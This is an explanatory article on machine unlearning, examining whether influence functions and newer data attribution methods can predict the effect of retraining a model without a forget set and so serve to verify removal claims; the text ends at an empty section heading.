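# Can cheap approximations verify that a model update removed what it was meant to remove?

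## What does it mean to remove something from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove particular training records, a piece of knowledge, or a learned association from a trained model. It grew out of data protection law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. Researchers often interpret this right as covering models trained on the data, though *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the point as unsettled. Copyright disputes and worries about dangerous knowledge have since become motives too. In each case, a developer updates the model and then makes a removal claim, a statement that the update removed a named thing.

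### How a record leaves its mark

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs a small batch of records through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the right answers. For a network that assigns probabilities to possible answers, the usual loss on a record is −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, write one such step as

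θ(next) = θ − η · Σ ∇ℓ(f(x), y)

where θ stands for the weights, ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss on a record with input x and right answer y, and η for a small constant that sets the size of the step. The sum runs over the records in the batch.

Deleting a customer's record from a database leaves the other records unchanged, but a trained network doesn't store each record separately. During training, the record changed many weights at once, in an update that combined its effect with those of the other records in the batch, and every later update started from the changed weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence of each update on all earlier ones among the main reasons removal is hard. The record's contribution can't simply be subtracted, because the rest of training would also have gone differently without it. Deleting the record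 from the company's storage keeps it out of the next model but doesn't change the current one.

### The model that never saw the records

The usual standard for removal is therefore a counterfactual model, the retrained reference, which is trained by the same procedure but without the records whose influence should be removed. Those records are called the forget set, and the remaining training records are called the retain set.

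There is no single retrained model, because training draws its starting weights at random, shuffles the records into batches at random, and often runs on parallel hardware whose timing varies. Two runs on identical data therefore end in different weights, and "the retrained model" refers to a range of possible models, some more likely than others. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that models with different weights may come from the same data, and that two models may happen to share the same weights even though they were trained on different data. The weights alone therefore cannot establish what data a model was trained on.

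Definitions of unlearning compare distributions. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact unlearning as requiring that the updated models have the same distribution as models retrained on the retain set. Approximate unlearning requires only that a chosen distance between the two distributions stay below a tolerance. The distance may compare weights or behaviour on some set of prompts, and a model can be close on one measure and far off on another. A claim of approximate unlearning is therefore incomplete until the developer names both the distance and the tolerance. Certified unlearning adds a proof that the result meets a bound, usually in a form borrowed from differential privacy.

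The retrained reference will get many of the forgotten records right, since it generalises from the records that remain. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes removal in this sense as taking away only what the model gained from training on the forgotten records. The paper measures that gain for a single record with a memorization score: the probability that a model trained with the record predicts its label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model would call it a chair only if it had been trained to. An ordinary cat photograph scores close to zero. If the forget set holds only ordinary photographs, and each has little influence on the model's predictions for the others or for the remaining records, the correct update leaves the model unchanged.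 An auditor who expected the model to fail on the deleted photographs would reject that update and might accept one that had damaged the model.

### Three different removal claims

Suppose a patient asks a hospital to withdraw her file from a diagnostic model. She wants the influence of her records gone, meaning that the model now looks like one trained without them. Retraining on the remaining files achieves this, but it may not make her condition private. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which the training data still includes people similar to the person whose records were removed. A user enters some facts about that person, such as an address and demographic details, and the retrained model combines them with patterns from the similar people to reveal the person's health status.

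*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can still complete passages that were deleted from their training data. The researchers trained language models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch and collected passages of 50 tokens (word fragments) whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages word for word. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models could still complete about 1%. The researchers found near-duplicates in the data for every surviving passage they looked up in the first case, and those near-duplicates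 arguably belonged in the forget set too. The 1% is better evidence that models can infer text they never saw, and it leans towards predictable material such as counting in Roman numerals. How much a model can still reproduce after removal therefore depends heavily on where the developer draws the boundary of the forget set.

Claiming that a model has lost a piece of knowledge or a capability goes further than claiming that particular records were removed. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making biological weapons has some of the relevant documents but cannot list them all. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the right comparison is a model trained without any example of the behaviour, including examples that nobody has found. They illustrate this with a toy dataset of shapes from which someone removes two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three still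 classifies circles correctly because many circles remain, but it misclassifies the star because few stars remain. A model with both concepts removed would fail on every circle and every star. They also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built to remove known records failed badly when only part of the corruption was known. For very general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, they concede that there may be no natural set of records to leave out, in which case there is no retrained model to compare with.

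A test can also make the opposite error, indicating that material is gone when its influence remains. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning examples that the developer had no right to use. After an update, the model can no longer answer the questions in that dataset, so it passes a removal test based on them. But if it still solves a broad range of hard problems that a model retrained without the examples could not, the examples still influence it.

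The narrowest claim is that a single stored association or concept has been removed. Triantafillou and colleagues use the example of the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. A developer can edit the model so that it names Rome instead, and a good edit also holds when the prompt is reworded to "the landmark known as the Eiffel Tower". A successful edit does not show that the influence of any training record is gone, because every travel guide that helped teach the model about Paris has still shaped the weights. The scope of the claim is also unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France must also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Whoever makes the claim has to decide this, because it can't be calculated.

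### Suppression and deletion

Suppression stops a model from outputting information that its weights still contain. The simplest example is an output filter, a separate program that blocks certain answers and leaves the weights unchanged. Training a model to refuse certain questions changes the weights, but the information may remain in them.

For example, in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked a language model what year a party described in a news article took place. The correct answer was 2005. After each of three unlearning methods, the model gave a wrong year, such as 2004 or 2000. They then trained a small decoder to read answers from the model's internal activations a few layers before the output, and it produced 2005 for all three methods. This is only one example, but the paper reports substantial leakage of this kind across three standard benchmarks.

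A model can retain information that doesn't affect its output. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Only differences between scores affect the output, so a shift in the internal numbers that raises every score equally leaves the output unchanged. Information stored along the direction of that shift remains in the model but can't be detected from its output. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, tracing apparent forgetting to neurons that hide the target knowledge rather than erase it.

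Whether suppression is good enough depends on the purpose. Bogen and colleagues think it may suffice under some laws but would probably not satisfy one that required the removal of training data. Suppression can also move a model away from the retrained reference. A model that refuses every question about a topic scores zero on a test of forgotten answers, while a retrained model would often give partly correct answers.

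### Carrying out a removal and verifying it

Retraining from scratch without the records removes them perfectly, but someone who receives only the finished model cannot see that this was done. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats verification as a separate problem. Most models run on a company's servers, and the company has to convince people who cannot inspect the model. The survey divides checks into those that examine the model's responses and those that examine its weights or quantities computed from them. A model may pass one check and fail another, so a company can publish whichever result it prefers.

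Membership inference is a common check on responses, in which a tester guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analysed a simple form that uses only the loss. Training lowers the loss on training records, so a low loss suggests membership. Suppose the tester sets a loss threshold of 0.5. A record whose right answer gets a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 and counts as a member, while one whose right answer gets 0.3 has a loss of about 1.2 and counts as a non-member. The rule works better the more a model overfits, that is, the more its loss on fresh data exceeds its loss on training data.

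The rule's weakness is that some records are easy enough for a model to predict well without having trained on them. Carlini and colleagues tested the rule on an image classifier trained on 25,000 photographs, with another 25,000 as non-members, and it was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the rule should be most reliable at identifying members, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly classified every photograph as a non-member.

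That second figure comes from a model that nobody had tampered with, so it is less reassuring than it seems for an auditor who hopes for a "non-member" verdict on the forget set. Several unlearning methods deliberately raise the loss on the forget set, which will produce that verdict whether or not the update removed anything else.

Better tests check whether the loss is low for that particular record by comparing it with the losses of other models trained with and without the record, which again requires training many models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied such a test to language models of up to a billion weights. The test beat chance but scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Triantafillou and colleagues note that membership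 inference is the wrong tool for testing claims about knowledge, because a model can show no trace of particular documents and still hold all the knowledge in them.

### Why developers look for something cheaper

Retraining a large model from scratch repeats all the earlier computation. Deletion requests arrive one at a time, possibly by the thousands. A company can collect them and retrain at intervals, but for the largest models even occasional retraining is often impractical.

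Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact retraining by preparing for it during the original training. In their method, sharded training, the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A record can influence only the model for its own shard, so deleting it requires retraining only that model. The developer also trains on each shard in slices, saving the weights before adding each new slice, so retraining can resume from the last save before the record was added.

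With 20 shards of 50 slices each, sharded training handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on a dataset of house-number images 2.45 times faster, while losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. The speed-up shrinks as the number of requests grows, because they affect more shards: 8 requests spread at random over 20 shards affect about 7 of them. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and top-5 accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from an already trained network cut that loss to about two points, but the scheme then doesn't cover the records used to train that network. A developer also can't add sharding to a model already trained in the ordinary way, because it has no shards to retrain.

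For models that already exist, three cheaper substitutes are in wide use.

An influence function uses gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate how the model would change if a training record had less weight. A developer can apply the estimated change to the model's parameters. An auditor can instead use it to predict what retraining would have done.

Approximate unlearning methods adjust the trained model, often with a short run of further training that raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Some versions add random noise and have a proven bound, but most are supported only by test results.

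Closed-form edits use a formula to directly compute a change to the weights, typically in a few layers, so that the model gives a new answer to a chosen prompt and keeps its old answers to other prompts. Developers use them to change single associations, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

Of the three, only the influence function predicts the retrained reference, which gives a prediction that an update could be checked against. That prediction must be computed separately from the update. If a developer uses the same influence estimate to change the weights and to check them, any error in the estimate cancels out in the comparison, and the check misses it.

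## How well do influence functions predict the effect of retraining?

An influence function can help check a removal only if its prediction is close to what retraining would have produced. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to measure how much a fitted model depends on single observations. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to neural networks and made it fast enough to use on them.

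### From one record's weight to a change in the model

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on a record z when the model has weights θ. Training on n records looks for the weights that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

and θ̂ denotes the weights at the minimum. Every record counts for 1/n of this average. Now give one record z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ), and call the new minimum θ(ε). With ε = 0 this is the existing model. With ε = −1/n the extra term cancels the record's share of the average, and the minimum is the model retrained without it.

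At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Solving this exactly would mean retraining. But if ε is small, θ(ε) lies near θ̂, and a first-order expansion gives a good approximation: each gradient is roughly its value at θ̂ plus its rate of change times the shift Δ = θ(ε) − θ̂. The rate of change of a gradient is a Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. With H for the Hessian of R at θ̂, the condition becomes

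∇R(θ̂) + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε · ∇²L(z, θ̂)] · Δ ≈ 0

The first term is zero because θ̂ minimises R. The term ε · ∇²L(z, θ̂) · Δ multiplies two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. This leaves Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂), and setting ε = −1/n gives the predicted effect of removing the record:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient points in the direction that increases the removed record's loss, which is roughly the direction the weights move when the model is retrained without that record. The inverse Hessian adjusts the direction and sets the distance. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training records. The weights move far in directions that raise those records' loss only slightly, and barely move in directions that raise it steeply.

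An auditor usually cares about behaviour more than weights. Multiplying the predicted change in weights by the gradient of the loss on a test record gives the predicted change in that loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

This adds a second straight-line approximation to the first. The derivation also assumes that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and that training reached that point.

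The formula uses the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so Koh and Liang never construct the full matrix. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and an iterative solver can find H⁻¹ · ∇L(z_test, θ̂) using only these products. The result can then be reused for every training record by multiplying it by that record's gradient.

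### Five numbers

A small example shows where the errors come from. Suppose the model is a single number θ and the loss on a record z is (θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the records. For the records 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the mean is 4. Retraining without the 10 lowers θ by 1.5, to 2.5.

At θ = 4, the gradient of the loss on the record 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the second derivative of the average loss is 2. The influence function therefore predicts that θ will change by (1/5) × (1/2) × (−12) = −1.2, to 2.8. The predicted change is four fifths of the true change.

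The missing fifth comes from the term that the derivation dropped. H still includes the curvature of the removed record, whereas a Newton step on the retained loss leaves it out. At θ = 4, the summed loss of the four remaining records has a gradient of 12 and a second derivative of 8, so the Newton step lowers θ by 12/8 = 1.5, to exactly 2.5. The influence estimate divides the same gradient by 10, the curvature of all five records, so it lowers θ by only 1.2. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that a single Newton step is always exact when the loss is quadratic. A neural network's loss isn't quadratic, so the Newton step makes errors there too.

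The prediction for a test record can be even less accurate. For a test record of 3, the loss is 1 under the original model and 0.25 under the retrained one. The gradient of that loss at θ = 4 is 2, so the influence function predicts a change of 2 × (−1.2) = −2.4. This linear approximation falls below the loss curve's minimum of zero and gives a loss of −1.4, which is impossible for a square.

### Early tests on neural networks

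Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that a logistic regression model had misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss. They then retrained the model once for each of the 500, leaving out only that image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Logistic regression has no hidden layers and a bowl-shaped loss, so the derivation covers this case.

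They also tried a small convolutional network, which the derivation doesn't cover. They used the 100 most influential images, and after each deletion they continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch. They judged that the estimates were still useful. But the network had only 2,600 weights, and Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, noted that it was one of the few deep networks for which anyone had shown the method to work.

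Basu and colleagues tested how far that success extended. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because a network for it is small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly. They scored the predictions with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 when predictions and retraining rank the training records by influence in the same order, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

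For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay it was 0.508, and the researchers had to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal (damping) because the Hessian had no inverse. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also dropped considerably at eight layers, and the predicted weight changes were especially inaccurate in networks with more than five layers.

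The quality of the estimates also varied with the test record, across several datasets and architectures. This is a problem for an auditor who validates the method on some test records and then relies on it for others. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the retraining results were too noisy to be a reliable standard for judging the estimates.

The Iris comparison was fairly easy because the retraining again started from the trained weights and ran for 7,500 more steps. The retrained reference starts from random weights, so it can differ from the original model in many more ways.

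### What the estimates approximate instead

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) agreed that influence estimates often don't match the results of retraining in neural networks, but disagreed about what the mismatch means. They split it into five parts.

The warm-start gap arises because the derivation approximates the loss only near the trained weights. If the loss is bowl-shaped, training ends at the same minimum wherever it starts. But a neural network's loss has many minima, so retraining from random weights may end at a distant one.

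The proximity gap comes from damping, which adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. This is equivalent to penalising movement away from the old weights, so the estimate describes a model kept close to them. The non-convergence gap exists because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Further training then changes the model even if nobody deletes any data, and the comparison wrongly counts that change as an effect of the deletion.

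The last two parts are approximation errors. Linearisation error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line, which is why the five-number example gave 2.8 instead of 2.5. Solver error comes from computing the inverse Hessian only approximately. Bae and colleagues measured all five parts on tasks that included image classification and language modelling. The first three dominated, and for most networks linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller.

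The three gaps suggested that influence functions were accurately estimating something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of a record z, it is the set of weights θ that minimises

(1/n) · Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ stands for the existing weights, whether or not training had finished, and f(θ, xᵢ) for the model's prediction on record i. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new prediction lies from the old one; for squared loss it is the squared difference. The first term therefore keeps the predictions on the training data where they were, the second raises the loss on the removed record, and the third keeps the weights close to their old values.

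The researchers compared the alternatives by deleting 20 random MNIST training images, one at a time, and measuring the change in test loss. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and each of three references.

| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Further training from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
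| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 in either direction. Even so, the estimates show no sign of predicting the effect of retraining from the original random weights, which is the closest of the three to the retrained reference.

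Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled training records. That is reasonable, because someone looking for bad labels can inspect the flagged records afterwards. But the PBRF may not be good enough for verifying a removal. For the usual losses, its first term amounts to training on the old model's predictions in place of the true labels. The old model had learned from the removed record, so these predictions include anything the record taught it about other inputs. An update could therefore match the PBRF exactly and still be far from a model that never saw the record.

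### Doubts about the tests themselves

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the earlier experiments could support their conclusions in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. Weight decay still helped, but neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect, which suggests that part of the earlier decline was due to chance. On MNIST, the estimates clearly correlated with the effects of retraining only for a small fully connected network, and the correlation fell sharply for larger ones.

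They found two faults in the procedure. The first is that the score, a rank correlation, can be similar for good and poor predictions. It is about 0.85 both when predicted and actual changes agree well apart from their scale and when they differ widely. The second is the practice of retraining from the trained weights to save time. In their MNIST network the test loss jumped sharply during this retraining, a sign that the model had left the minimum around which the influence function makes its approximation. The effect to predict is also tiny when one record is deleted from a large dataset, since each image in MNIST carries a weight of only about 0.000016.

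Epifano and colleagues conclude that the evidence for fragility is weak, but do not claim that the estimates are accurate. Their conclusion is more useful for defending influence functions as an explanatory tool than for auditing, which requires positive evidence that the predictions are right.

Because retraining can produce a range of models, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, look for training records that change the distribution of an output over many training runs, including records that change its spread but not its average. They also show that influence functions are a limiting case of this approach, without assuming a bowl-shaped loss. This gives the formula a better theoretical basis in deep learning than the original derivation did. One retraining run can't show whether a prediction was right, because the effect of deleting a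 record may be smaller than the variation between runs.

### Removing many records at once

Removal requests often cover a group of records, such as everything one person wrote. The standard influence estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, and it becomes less accurate as the group grows.

The five numbers show why. Removing the 4 as well as the 10 lowers the true mean to 2, but the influence estimate stays at 2.8 because the 4 equals the original mean and so has a gradient of zero there. Once the 10 is gone, though, the mean is below 4, so removing the 4 lowers it further. When k of n records are removed, the influence estimate of a mean recovers only the fraction (n − k)/n of the true change. That is four fifths for one record out of five, three fifths for two, and half when half the data is removed.

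Larger models show the same tendency. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply, and the warm-start gap also grew, as they removed a larger share of an MNIST network's training data. Rubinstein and Hopkins cite earlier experiments in which influence functions captured the general pattern of removal effects but often substantially underestimated their size, especially in models with many weights.

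Rubinstein and Hopkins also worked out how the error scales, for logistic regression on idealised random data. With n records, d weights and k records removed at random, the average error of a Newton step grows as kd/n². The average gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate grows as

(k^(3/2) · d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) · d^(3/2)) / n²

leaving out logarithmic factors. When the model has many more weights than there are records to remove, the second term dominates, and the influence estimate's error exceeds the Newton step's by a factor of roughly √(d/k). With 10,000 weights and 100 deletions, that is about ten. The Newton step costs more because it needs a new inverse Hessian for every forget set, whereas influence functions can reuse one. Some certified unlearning methods accept this cost and add noise to the result. The theory assumes that n is much larger than both k² and d², so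 it can't vouch for a large neural network, which typically has more weights than training records.

Influence functions can also mispredict the effect of removing similar records. If a training set holds two nearly identical photographs, removing either one changes the model little, because the model can still learn the same thing from the other. Removing both can change it a lot, but the standard estimate misses this because it adds the two small effects. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested groups chosen to be similar, comparing the estimates with models retrained from scratch on six combinations of dataset and model. The rank correlation between the standard estimate and the retraining results ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. Such groups resemble real forget sets, since one patient's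 files or one author's books have a lot in common.

Their remedy accounts for the curvature of the test loss, which adds a term for every pair of records in the group. In the five-number example, with 3 as the test record, the correction raises the predicted loss from an impossible −1.4 to 0.04. The true loss is 0.25. Some error remains because the correction doesn't change the predicted weight, which is still 2.8. In the experiments, the correction raised the rank correlation in all six settings, by up to 0.67.

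A group's predicted effect is a sum, so a prediction near zero may mean either that no record in the group matters much or that several have large effects that cancel, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They took random groups, each a tenth of the MNIST training set, and split each group into two clusters. In one group, the two clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several of the ten digits. An auditor who checked only the total effect might see a prediction of "no change" and accept a model that nobody had updated.

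### Tests on language models

Researchers cannot compute the exact Hessian of a large language model or retrain the model for each record, so they have mostly tested whether influence functions can find the training data responsible for a known behaviour.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. Llama almost always refused harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, but complied with about 90% of them after fine-tuning on a mixture, so the harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible. The researchers then used three influence methods to find the training example that contributed most to a harmful answer. With 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples, the methods picked a harmful one for Llama at least 92% of the time. With 20 harmful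 and 230 harmless examples, they did so between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for picking at random. A much simpler method, comparing the model's internal activations on the training example and the harmful answer, succeeded 97.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence, since a change in the weights need not change behaviour. Redundancy may also have contributed. Removing one harmful example while 19 others remain might barely change the model, so a low score for each could be a fair prediction of the effect of retraining without that one record. Such scores would still mislead a developer who used them to decide which records to delete.

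In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo and colleagues used influence scores to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. Choosing by the standard estimate, which adds up individual influences, gave an average score of 57.3 over seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from choosing at random. Adding their pairwise correction raised the score to 66.9.

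Two studies from late 2026 trained language models from scratch with and without selected data, which is closer to testing removal. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For test items that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

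On average the methods favoured the relevant sentences, but the results varied widely. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten sentences a method ranked highest contained the construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best influence method reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35%. In a model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, for example Paris without France.

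Such sentences may still have helped teach the fact. When the researchers removed sentences linking the two things, along with many that mentioned only one, accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell by less than four percentage points. Influence functions may therefore have identified real but indirect evidence, or they may have been wrong. The experiment doesn't show which, and it used only one random seed per setting.

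Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the effect of indirect evidence by removing it from the training data. They trained five models of 67 million weights on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they identified the 60,000 most influential sentences among those that did not show it directly, then retrained from scratch without them. Each new model had the same starting weights and data order as the original, which removed much of the run-to-run variation.

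Accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models, and the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The damage was also specific, since removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on another. This is strong evidence that influence functions can identify a group of sentences that a small language model depends on. Dai and colleagues add that the result doesn't show that the scores predict the size of a removal's effect. Even this result required 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours.

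### Why a good ranking cannot verify a removal

Most of these tests measure how well influence functions rank the outcomes of retraining. A common measure is the linear datamodeling score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes it for GPT-2 by retraining the model on 100 different halves of the data. For each half, the method adds up the influence scores of the records in it to predict the loss on a test passage. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

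A method can score perfectly on such a measure and still underestimate the changes. In the five-number example, removing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 one at a time changes the mean by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −1.5. The influence estimates are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −1.2. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same, but every estimate except the zero is a fifth too small in magnitude. For removals of different halves of a long list of numbers, the estimates would still rank the resulting means perfectly, but each would predict only half of the true change.

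Choi and colleagues therefore also report R², which falls when predictions have the wrong size. The standard estimate ranked groups accurately in their experiments, but rescaling it for each group improved R² on all three of their models. For a logistic regression model with 30% of its data removed, weighting two clusters separately raised R² further, from 0.891 to 0.945. They measured R² against the PBRF, so even the corrected figures don't reflect the three gaps between the PBRF and retraining.

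Ranking is enough for a developer who wants to find the records that matter most, but an auditor with one forget set and one updated model needs to know whether the update went far enough. Suppose the auditor of the five-number model uses the influence estimate as the target and allows a tolerance of 0.1. A developer who moves the model to 2.8 passes, although a fifth of the record's effect remains, while one who retrains without the record gets 2.5 and fails. To choose a tolerance that allows the correct result to pass, the auditor would have to know how large the estimate's error is for similar forget sets, and measuring that error requires retrained models.

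## Can better data attribution stand in for retraining?

Data attribution methods predict how a model's outputs depend on its training records. Influence functions are one such method, and much of their error on deep networks comes from assuming that training reached the single minimum of a convex loss. Newer methods avoid this assumption, some by following the actual training run step by step and others by learning from thousands of retrained models. If their predictions came close enough to the outputs of a model retrained without the removed records, an auditor could compare an updated model with the predictions instead of retraining.

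### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training record an importance w, a number that multiplies its loss during training. An importance of 1 means that the record counts as usual, and 0 means that it is absent. Once the developer fixes the network's starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, any output of the final model is a function f of these importances. MAGIC predicts the output after removing a set S of records as

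f(all importances 1) − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ

where the sum runs over the records in S, and ∂f/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as record i gains importance. Like a classical influence estimate, this is a straight-line approximation. But the derivative runs through every step of the real training run, so it needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a finished minimum.

A two-step training run shows how this works. The model is a single number θ that starts at 0, and each step uses one record z:

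θ(next) = θ + ½ · w · (z − θ)

With the records 4 and then 10, θ goes from 0 to 2 to 6. MAGIC finds the first record's influence by working backwards from the final θ. The second step halves any change in θ made by the first. Raising the first record's importance changes θ after step one at a rate of 2, so its influence on the final θ is ½ × 2 = 1. MAGIC therefore predicts 6 − 1 = 5 without that record, which matches retraining. The second record's influence is 4, and the prediction for removing it alone, 2, is also right. For removing both, MAGIC predicts 6 − (1 + 4) = 1, but a model trained on nothing stays at 0. The prediction is wrong because the second record moves θ further when the first is absent, and adding their separate influences ignores this.

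Working backwards through a real training run requires the state of the network at every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, estimate that storing every state would take terabytes even when training on handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning short stretches of training. Storage then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but each rerun has to reproduce the original states.

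Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They repeatedly retrained the network with a random 1% of the photographs removed and compared the predicted test losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for the best earlier method. The correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instruction data, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also about the right size, whereas the earlier methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

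These results depend on conditions that an auditor may not be able to meet. The prediction describes what one particular run would have produced with the same random choices. A developer who honestly retrains with new random choices will get a result that differs somewhat from the prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging predictions over several runs gives the usual kind of counterfactual, but this multiplies the computation required.

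Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the importances causes only a small change in the derivatives. Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives through standard training runs are often infinite and generally unhelpful. They got usable ones by changing the training setup, for example by placing normalisation layers before the activation functions and scaling down the network's final output, which slightly reduced accuracy. A simpler workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and differentiate only through the rest, but the prediction then ignores the influence of data seen in those first steps. As with sharded training, the developer has to prepare in advance. An auditor needs the training data and a reproducible run as well as the finished model.

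Accuracy also falls as the removed share grows, because the straight line extends further from the point where it touches the curve. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, measured correlations of 0.91 for 1% removals and 0.78 for 5% on CIFAR-10. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages, the correlation stayed above 0.99 at both sizes. This result covers only the fine-tuning data, since every run started from the same pretrained model.

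### What a prediction costs

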